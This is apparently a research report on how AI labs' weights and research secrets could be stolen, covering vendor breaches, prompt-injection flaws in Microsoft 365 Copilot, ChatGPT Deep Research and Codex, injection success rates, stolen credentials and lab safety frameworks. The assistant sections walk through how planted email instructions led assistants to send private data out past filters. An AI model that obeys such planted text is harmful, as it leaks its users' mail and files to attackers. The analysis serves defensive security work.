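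| Mixpanel, 2025 | Analytics vendor | None | None | None | None |
| Mercor, 2026 | Tampered AI package at a data supplier | None reported | Possibly labs' training data methods | The malware was built to collect them | None directly; the data reportedly helped the Mythos group |
| Mythos, 2026 | A contractor's worker | None reported | None reported | The worker misused existing access | Yes |
| TanStack at OpenAI, 2026 | Tampered package | None reported | OpenAI found no loss | Taken from code repositories | None reported |
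| TanStack at Mistral, 2026 | Tampered package | None reported | Disputed | Taken from customers' machines | None reported |
| Hacktron and OpenAI, 2026 | Forum sharing a login with staff accounts | None: the repository reportedly held none | Within reach; limited reads | Login tokens, some of them employees' | None reported |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | The company's internal credentials | Incomplete weights from some customers | Customers' data sets | Customers' keys | None reported |

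Every row of the table except possibly the first involves an outside company or its software, but only in the Mercor and Fireworks cases did the intruder's route in involve AI software or an AI service. In both, the intruder reached the supplier's own systems and the customer material stored on or connected to them. In none of the table's cases did an intruder get into a leading lab's accounts through an outside assistant, the way one got into Vercel's.

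The research secrets column has more entries than the weights column, as the threat models would predict. A lab doesn't need to send weight files to a forum or an analytics company.

### Why the lack of confirmed weight theft is weak evidence

The public learns of a weight theft only if somebody notices it, works out what was taken and discloses it, and any of these steps can easily fail.

No published account suggests that OpenAI noticed the Hacktron team before the team reported itself. According to Trent, the researchers wrote that Shopify was the only company in their campaign to notice anything. The researchers were not trying especially hard to hide, whereas a state's hackers would be. The size of a weight file makes its theft easier to detect only if the lab monitors the place where the copying happens.

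Days after Lapsus$ published samples, Mercor's customers still had no public answer about whether their training methods had been exposed. A lab that no longer has the relevant logs could truthfully say it had found no evidence of theft, even if a theft had occurred.

OpenAI disclosed the Mixpanel breach the day after it received the affected data, but kept the 2023 intrusion private for more than a year. Unlike the 2023 intrusion, the Mixpanel breach involved customers' personal information. Weights and research notes usually don't contain any, so labs have had less pressure to disclose their loss, although newer incident-reporting duties may change that. The public learned about the 2023 intrusion and the Mythos access from journalists, and about the Hacktron break-in from the researchers who carried it out, seven weeks afterward. Governments may also know of thefts that they keep secret,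 since several of RAND's experts reported attacks that have never become public.

The lack of public reports of stolen weights is more reassuring the more likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought there was a 10% chance that a thief had stolen a leading model's weights by now. If such a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). If it had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 9% (0.09 ÷ 0.99).

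The first figure is more plausible for criminals, who have to advertise what they want to sell, and for careless insiders. The leaked Meta and Mistral models became known because people posted them online. The second figure better fits a state that wants the model for its own use, since it could run the model on its own computers for years without showing it to anyone.

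## Tests of assistants by security researchers

Security researchers who manage to read an organization's documents through an assistant in a test usually publish their findings once the developer has had time to fix the flaw, whereas a state that did this to a lab would have strong reason to keep it secret. The researchers' reports therefore provide evidence that does not depend on a victim noticing a theft. In most of these tests the weakness is in the assistant itself, so an attacker could exploit it without first breaking into a vendor or stealing a token.

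### Why a connected assistant is exposed

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes a "lethal trifecta" of features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. An email assistant can easily have all three. It needs access to private mail to work, and any stranger can send it text by emailing the user.

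An assistant that cannot send email may still leak private data by opening a web page or displaying an image from another site, because the request for that page or image can carry the data to whoever runs the site.

All three involve prompt injection, which is planted text that an assistant follows as if its user had written it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that follows its instructions, without having to choose a victim.

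### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes an attacker who had no account at the victim's company and could only send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email along with her other material, follow the instructions in it, and put private data in its answer in a form that her browser then sent to the attacker.

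The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. She did have to use Copilot, but most people who have it eventually will.

Copilot could read the user's mail and any files the user could open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context when it answered. For a researcher at an AI lab, that might include project plans or results.

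Microsoft already had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed links to outside sites, and a browser rule blocked content from unapproved addresses. The attack got past all of them, so a lab could not safely have relied on several defences in a row to stop it.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May. The public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers had nothing to install, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. For the roughly four months between the report and the fix, customers were relying on a product with a serious flaw that they did not know about.

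Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). According to both, the attacker needed no existing access.

### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web in the same session. In the ShadowLeak tests, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and send it to an outside website. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

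The 100% success rate overstates the risk, because the researchers had tailored the email to the product they were testing. A real attacker would have had to guess which tools the victim had connected and what she would ask the assistant for.

The data's exit point is the more worrying detail for a lab. In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's own browser, where her company's monitoring had at least some chance of recording it. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, so the theft might have left no trace on any machine the employer controlled.

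The security company Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025 and published it in September, after OpenAI had fixed it. Public accounts describe no use of the flaw outside the researchers' own tests.

### GitHub tokens in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works on code that customers keep on GitHub. For each task, it uses a short-lived OAuth token to copy the code into a temporary environment. Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, found that an attacker could steal that token through the name of a branch, which is a separate line of work within a code project. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that Codex could run part of the name as a command.

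This was command injection, an old kind of programming mistake, and it did not involve the language model. A developer can reliably stop a program from treating a name as a command, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to stop a language model from treating a sentence in an email as an instruction.

An attacker with a stolen token could have accessed private code and automated workflows. The extent depended on what the customer had allowed Codex to access, and some companies give it broad permissions across many repositories. The token was short-lived, but SecurityWeek points out that an attacker could have automated the theft and used the token before it expired. The flaw also affected the versions of Codex that run on developers' own machines, where it put locally stored credentials at risk.

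According to *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026), an attacker needed write access to the repository. Sending someone an email would not have been enough, but a single branch could have affected several people working on the same project. To target a lab's private code, the attacker would already have to be an insider or have hijacked an account. Open-source projects that a lab's engineers contribute to are easier to get into, as the attack on Nx through one contributor showed.

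BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025 and OpenAI issued a first fix a week later, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*. OpenAI had added further hardening by 30 January, and BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March 2026. OpenAI classed the flaw as critical. Vaughan, writing on a personal site, reports no known exploitation, but OpenAI's own logs would be much better evidence.

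Other researchers have found more flaws in Codex. Check Point Research reported one in the command-line version on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in 13 days. Another came from the hacking contest Pwn2Own, and exploiting it required the user to open a malicious folder. The researcher reported it on 2 June 2026, and OpenAI had issued a fix by 10 September, when the Zero Day Initiative published its notice, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026).

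| Flaw | What the assistant was connected to | What could have leaked | Misuse found | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail and files in Microsoft 365 | Mail and files the employee could open | None, according to Microsoft | About four months |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail and the web | Contents of the inbox | None reported | Less than three months |
| Codex branch names | Code on GitHub | Tokens for private code and workflows | None, according to Vaughan | One week for the first fix, about six weeks for the rest |

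### How far a demonstration applies to a lab

Each of these tests proves that an attack was possible against one product at one time, but not that anyone else carried it out. Usually only the developer can check that. Microsoft knew from January 2025 what an EchoLeak attack looked like and could search its own records for one, so its statement deserves some weight. A customer could not have searched for a ShadowLeak attack, because the evidence was on OpenAI's servers.

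The tests also do not show that any AI lab was vulnerable. To be vulnerable, a lab would have needed to use the product, connect it to accounts that held research, and let it read text from outsiders. OpenAI is the lab most likely to have been exposed to the branch-name flaw in Codex, because the Hacktron team found an employee's Codex connected to the company's main code repository in July 2026. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then, and it is not public whether the same connection existed in December 2025.

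The number of published flaws in an assistant does not measure its risk, because researchers tend to choose popular products and publish the attacks that work. Codex may have more known flaws than a smaller rival simply because more people have examined it.

By June 2025 Willison had seen attacks like EchoLeak succeed against a dozen products. When the same attack works on software from many companies, the likely cause is the combination of features they share, so fixing one product leaves the others exposed.

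None of the three assistants was connected to stored model weights in the tests. An attack like EchoLeak would give a thief, without a break-in, some of what the first two of the five premises in the chain from a vendor to the weights provide. The other three premises would still have to hold for the thief to reach the weights.

### How often injections succeed against current models

AI developers now measure how often prompt injection works on their models. In a typical test, the model works through scenarios such as fixing code or handling a web page, while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The testers calculate the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

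Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, are among the most detailed. The table gives the main ones. The "added defences" check incoming material for injected instructions. In the browser test, they include a second check that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without added defences | With added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% chance that at least one attempt succeeds | Not tested |
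| Coding, newest automated attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

Much of the range from zero to more than half comes from differences between the attackers. The known attacks in the first row came from public competitions run by the testing company Gray Swan. For the coding test, Gray Swan built an automated attacker and trained it on the same 40 scenarios it would later face. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" because a real attacker would not know the target's set-up so well and might be caught after repeated attempts. The 56.87% figure therefore probably overstates the everyday risk. A state that could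 buy the same coding agent and practise on it for months might come closer to the test conditions than an ordinary criminal.

Another cause of the high coding figure is a filter in Fable 5.1 that hands requests resembling hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter is meant to stop customers from using the model for hacking, but it made the attacks in that test more likely to succeed. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

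In the fixed set, the scenarios where a model calls outside tools are probably the closest to an assistant that fetches mail and documents. Fable 5.1's failure rate in those scenarios was 0.0% after 15 attempts. This is good news for labs, but the set covers only attacks that people had already invented, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can create false confidence.

Other companies' models did much worse on the same set. The best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan ran the comparison, but Anthropic chose to publish it, and the other models may have had different safeguards. Even so, a lab whose staff use several assistants should worry more about the weakest one than about the average.

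OpenAI's figures come from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 97.13% of the hidden attacks (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026), so it failed against 2.87%. Hidden attacks are the relevant ones for a connected assistant, because an outsider can't type into an employee's chat.

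Results from automated attackers also suggest that older tests by human experts understated the risk. In an OpenAI test, the automated attacker GPT-Red found a working attack against the earlier model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* describes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in October 2026, and says no other known benchmark has produced any. The company benefits if customers are worried, but the result is a reason not to treat clean results on other tests as final.

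### Change over the past year

On most tests, models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts and 33.6% of the time within ten attempts. Fable 5.1's ten-attempt figure in September 2026 was 0.7%, though on a different set of attacks.

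Operating a computer's screen used to be one of the areas where assistants were most vulnerable to attack. According to VentureBeat, attackers given 200 attempts in February 2026 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's later test had 14 scenarios, and Fable 5.1 failed in only two.

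Web browsing also became more secure, and much of the gain came from defences around the model. In May, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat.

But attackers have improved as well. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the summer, the model's failure rate on Gray Swan's set was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In September Anthropic reported 4.8%, but the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the difference. In coding, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in February's test, but by September the newest automated attacker succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against the later Opus 5 when it had no added defences.

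The figures show how particular models performed against particular attackers, and a new attacker can quickly change the result. A lab that read only the February result could have wrongly concluded that prompt injection was no longer a problem for coding agents. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Why a low rate can still matter

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees of a lab, and each email has a 0.1% chance of succeeding against the employee's assistant, which is Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the fixed set. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An extra defence that stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would lower it to about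 22%.

At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the attacker would need only 24 emails for an even chance of at least one success. That rate comes from attacks by a powerful automated system, so an ordinary malicious email would probably succeed less often.

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The estimate was fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, presumably because attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and soon succeeded in others. Repeating similar attacks on one well-protected assistant therefore helps an attacker less than the estimate implies.

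A single success may also gain the attacker very little, because it exposes only some of what one employee can read, and most employees' mail does not contain a lab's best ideas. If only 50 of the 1,000 employees hold valuable research, the chance of reaching at least one of them is about 5%. An attacker who knew who those 50 were could write to them many times, but someone would be more likely to notice.

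In a public challenge in 2026, people made 6,000 attempts to hijack an email assistant, and all of them failed. Even if every attempt was independent, that result would rule out only success rates above about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison (2026) thinks model developers have made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using an assistant where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. The leak of an unpublished training method would be irreversible.

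## How often assistant accounts turn up in stolen credentials

An attacker who has an employee's login does not need to trick her assistant with a planted email. Criminals trade such logins in bulk. One of the most detailed public counts of stolen logins for AI services comes from Okta, which examined a single batch of infostealer data. Okta sells login security, so it benefits when companies worry about stolen sessions, but it published enough of its method and numbers for others to check its conclusions.

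### One batch of 5,871 infected computers

A seller gave the batch away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, with one folder for each computer. Okta's researchers searched the folders using text patterns that match specific services' login tokens and TruffleHog, a free program that finds keys and passwords. They counted each distinct token once and checked whether it had expired by the day of the release.

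The table gives five of the ten providers Okta listed. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Provider | Tokens | Unexpired | Share unexpired | Machines | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 | 7% |
| Notion | 90 | 79 | 88% | 86 | 1.5% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 | 0.4% |

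All these tokens come from the same batch, so the age of the infections should affect every provider similarly. The gap between Google's 94% and Anthropic's 29% therefore probably reflects how long each company lets a login last. Cursor's 50% is much less certain because it is based on only 32 tokens.

About 7% of the infected computers in the collection held an Anthropic token, a login for Claude. This is not the chance that a Claude user's computer is infected. A lab would need to know how many of its employees' computers are infected, which can't be estimated from a collection that contains only infected machines.

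Okta concludes that AI-related session tokens appeared "across the majority of infected machines". Its published machine counts support this only if Google tokens are included. A Google token opens a general Google account, whose owner may never have used Google's AI assistant. The seven services other than Google, Microsoft and Amazon account for at most 750 machines, or 13%.

That 13% leaves out ChatGPT. Okta counted encrypted login tokens separately and found 2,937, most of them set by OpenAI. It did not report how many machines they came from, and one browser can hold several, so the share of machines with a login for a dedicated AI service could be from about 7% to well over 13%.

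A general Google token could be more useful than a Claude token to a thief interested in a lab, because it also gives access to mail and documents if it belongs to a work account. Okta's Google figure combines work and personal accounts, so it does not show how many of the 4,144 machines exposed work accounts.

An unexpired token may also fail. The company may have revoked it after spotting the theft, or may accept requests only from its own network, and some newer tokens work only on the device that received them. Okta does not report any attempt to log in with the session tokens, but it found 24 API keys that still worked, about one for every 245 machines. The keys were for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two services that run other companies' models.

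Okta describes only one infected computer in detail. Its malware came from a tampered copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV, and the infection reported at Context.ai was similar.

### Larger counts of stolen AI logins

SpyCloud (2026), which sells protection against stolen logins, recovered 13.2 million infostealer logs, more than 2,200 times as many as in Okta's batch. Its *2026 Identity Exposure Report* lists 6.2 million credentials and login cookies for AI tools. Okta's percentages may not hold for SpyCloud's total, because sellers may keep their most valuable logs for paying customers.

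The number of these logins that still work matters more than the total. IBM found about 300,000 ChatGPT credentials for sale, about as many as the year before (IT Brew, 2026), but its *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) notes that the chatbot credentials the company observed were no longer valid. IBM could not count logins for assistants such as Google's and Microsoft's, because stolen data does not distinguish them from those companies' other logins. Okta dealt with the same problem by counting every Google account, which is one reason its figures are hard to compare with IBM's.

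Large numbers in criminal advertisements deserve even more caution. In February 2025 someone claimed to be selling more than 20 million OpenAI accounts. The threat-intelligence company KELA checked a sample of 30 and found every one in data from infostealer infections, so those logins probably came from account holders' computers, not from a break-in at OpenAI. The seller chose the sample, so it is no evidence that the other accounts existed.

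Logins that open several company systems at once endanger a lab more than chatbot accounts do. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* reports more than 1.17 million logs that contained both a company login and a session cookie for it, which can let a thief bypass a second authentication factor. Okta found no stolen sessions for its single sign-on service in its batch.

Mac users are also at risk. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* lists a Mac infostealer and several Windows ones among the malware that collects such data.

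Many thieves want to use the model rather than see what the employee typed into it. The security company CrowdStrike saw one group send nearly 200,000 requests through a company's AI account in two minutes, according to the news site Axios in *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026).

### Breaches that involve a third party

A theft from one of a lab's vendors can also expose the lab. The best-known figure for this kind of breach comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which found that a third party was involved in 48% of the breaches it analysed, up from 30% the year before. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. It draws on public reports, Verizon's own investigations and records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident-response firms.

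Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly. The definition covers breaches of a vendor that holds a customer's data and breaches in which an intruder enters the customer's systems through a vendor's connection, as at Salesloft. It also covers attacks through a flaw in software the victim had bought, even if nobody broke into the vendor.

Such flaws could account for much of the 48%. Verizon compared how attackers got in across roughly 20,000 breaches, and 31% of these, or about 6,200, began with a software flaw. Verizon counts most such attacks as third-party breaches. If it counted all 6,200 that way, they would make up nearly 60% of the third-party total, and only about a fifth of all breaches would resemble the vendor cases described earlier.

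The rise from 30% to 48% may also partly reflect changes in the data. Verizon added contributors and collected more records in bulk from large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. One break-in at a popular vendor can produce hundreds of customer breaches. If Verizon had counted all 700 organisations potentially affected through Drift, that one campaign would make up about 3% of the total.

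The 48% is a share of breaches that happened, so it cannot replace the invented 1% yearly chance of a break-in at each vendor in the earlier risk calculation. To estimate that chance, someone would have to follow a known set of vendors for a year and count how many had a break-in, even one that never made the news.

### Secrets leaked in code

Employees also leak credentials by accident. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) in code published on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024. Published code changes grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per change fell slightly. Secrets for AI services grew faster than code changes, rising 81% to 1,275,105.

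These totals depend on which secrets the scanner recognises. GitGuardian had earlier reported about 23.8 million secrets for 2024, and an increase from that figure to 28.65 million is 21%, not 34%. The company may have changed its method and recounted 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an academic analysis of how AI agents handle keys, cautions that GitGuardian's count is a vendor's measurement rather than a census, and that detecting a secret does not show that it worked.

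Few counts of exposed secrets include a test of whether the secrets work. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the publicly visible code of about 10 million websites for text that looked like a key, then sent each provider a harmless request to see whether it accepted the key. Of 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, 181 (about 17%) worked. Most of the others had the right format, but their owners had probably cancelled or replaced them. Across 14 services, the researchers confirmed 1,748 working keys, which had been visible for 12 months on average.

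Wiz's *Exposure Report* has the sample closest to the AI labs: the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of private AI firms that includes Anthropic. Wiz searched GitHub for these companies' secrets, including in deleted copies of code and employees' personal projects. Of the companies with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz verified.

At one company, which Wiz did not name, a leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Access to a private model there usually includes its weights, so a thief with this token might have skipped most of the steps needed to get from a vendor to the weights. Wiz does not report any misuse of the token or how capable the models were. This leak did not require an AI assistant either.

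### Apps connected to company accounts

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied apps for Microsoft 365. They found 8,232 in Microsoft's marketplace, but after combining several sources they had both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 apps. These apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each, and about a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than ten.

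The kind of permission an app has can matter more than how many it has. Some Microsoft permissions let an app act for one user, while others cover the whole organisation and usually need an administrator's consent. A thief who stole the credentials of an app with organisation-wide mail access could read every mailbox in the organisation.

Data from Google Workspace suggests that broad access is common there too. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) covers 22,332 apps connected at 21 of the company's customers:

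- 24.5% held permissions that Google classes as restricted, such as full access to Gmail or Drive.
- 47.2% had not been used for 90 days but kept their access.
- 181 of the 356 AI apps, or 51%, held permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted.

Material Security sells a tool for removing such apps, and its sample of 21 customers is small. The company says 91% of the AI apps appeared within 16 months, counting from January 2024. These dates fit only if the data ends in spring 2025, a year before publication.

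*Shadow AI* (Green, 2026) reports a more recent count from Push Security, another vendor. During one week in April 2026, Push Security's customers had an average of 17 AI apps connected to Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, with a maximum of 55. The earlier risk calculation assumed 50 integrations and an invented 1% risk for each. With 17 integrations, the yearly chance of at least one vendor break-in falls from 39.5% to about 16%.

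### No public count for AI labs

None of these samples identifies staff at the leading AI labs. Okta sorted tokens by the service they open, not by the owner's employer. Verizon's records are anonymous, and Material Security and Push Security do not name their customers. Wiz's list included Anthropic, but Wiz named only a few of the companies with leaks.

A lab that searched infostealer data for its own email addresses would miss employees who use personal accounts. Verizon found that 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. It also examined policy violations in which employees sent data to unauthorised AI tools, and research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of them. A stolen personal account could therefore contain a lab's research without any link to the lab's name.

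Labs do not publish how many of their employees' logins they find in stolen data, or how many of those logins still worked. Even if they did, the figures would not cover the staff of the labs' vendors.

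## What lab safety frameworks and laws promise about security

The largest AI labs publish policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will protect their models. These policies list dangerous abilities that a model might gain and the stricter safeguards each one would require. For instance, a lab that finds its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon should protect that model's weights better than it protected the previous model's.

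Under this approach, security depends on how much harm a stolen model could do to the public, regardless of its value to a rival. Research secrets, even valuable ones, mostly fall outside the thresholds because a training method cannot help anyone make a weapon until somebody has trained a model with it. The frameworks also give more space to who might steal a model than to how, and contain very little about vendors or connected apps.

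### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. For each dangerous ability, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It will argue for the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

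| Ability that triggers stronger security | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Serious help for people with basic training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, such as central control of third-party applications and software updates |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
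| Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress through automation | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

The recommendation on third-party applications is the only part of the policy that deals directly with connected tools. Under central control, the company would decide which apps may connect, which would prevent a single employee from giving an unknown vendor broad access, as one did at Vercel. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. The policy also mentions such controls only as an example of what good protection would probably involve, so the company could comply with the policy by other means.

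Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

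The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to therefore matters now. It recommends that a developer at this threshold have security of roughly SL4, a level RAND designed to stop leading state-backed groups. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold commits it to research projects and better logging, but not to reaching SL4 by any date.

The logging could help detect the use of a stolen login. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its records for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders, and a thief using an employee's account would look like an insider. But if the thief took documents from a vendor's servers, the evidence might exist only in the vendor's records.

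Anthropic keeps its goals with deadlines in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. One project tests how the company would work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to speed up more general security improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, had begun putting some of the controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the corresponding physical security, but concluded that it had "broadly achieved" the goal.

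Outsiders can see from this record that a date slipped and why, which is more than most security promises let them check. Only Anthropic can tell whether the prototype is any good.

### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and described the security measures as protecting weights against attackers not backed by a state. These measures included limits on how fast data can leave its systems, control over the software on staff devices, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* gives the aim of the security controls as preventing weight theft, so the controls could meet that aim even if training methods leaked.

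The fullest public description of Anthropic's security is older still. In October 2024 the company published a list of planned controls, many of them already in use. Anthropic (2026) kept the list on its policy page and labelled it non-binding. The list covers research secrets as well as weights. Staff would need specific permission to see training techniques, and the company would monitor access to its most valuable intellectual property. Staff computers would run only approved software, and Anthropic would scan software packages before anyone could download them. It would also plant fake model weights to expose intruders.

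This list covers tampered packages and extensions but does not mention OAuth grants. An employee can connect an online assistant to her work account without installing anything, so controlling the software on her laptop would not necessarily prevent the connection. Anthropic may well restrict such grants through its Google or Microsoft settings, as many companies do, but it does not promise to in these documents.

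### OpenAI's unspecified Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's summary, explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, and notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

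OpenAI needed those responses in summer 2026. On 7 August it determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it "defined and started implementing" stricter requirements during those weeks. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August while engineers moved them to safer systems.

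The delay was expensive, which is evidence that OpenAI took the threshold seriously. It also means the company was still writing the requirements when it needed to apply them. OpenAI has a fair defence, since nobody in April 2025 could have known exactly what Astra would be able to do. But outsiders can't check a promise to apply unspecified safeguards until the company specifies them.

The new requirements mostly concern the research environment and the AI agents running there. They include fewer permanent privileges and stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code. In its announcement, OpenAI does not discuss outside assistants connected to staff email.

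In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation and that some internal practices went beyond what the law requires. In August it said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Six companies compared

Companies change these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. For the other companies, the table uses texts from 2025, which may differ from the current versions.

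| Framework | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it should withstand | What it protects | Connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The three abilities described above | Non-state attackers under ASL-3; top-tier states only in the industry recommendations | Weights | Central control, as an industry recommendation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | No class of attacker named | Mainly the model | Not mentioned |
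| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels, such as speeding up AI research | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | Weights | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High or Critical risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, at High | Mainly the model | Not mentioned |
| Meta, February 2025 | High or Critical risk of catastrophic misuse | No class of attacker named | The model | Not mentioned |
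| xAI, August 2025 | No separate trigger; one standard | A motivated attacker not backed by a state | "Critical model information" | Not mentioned |

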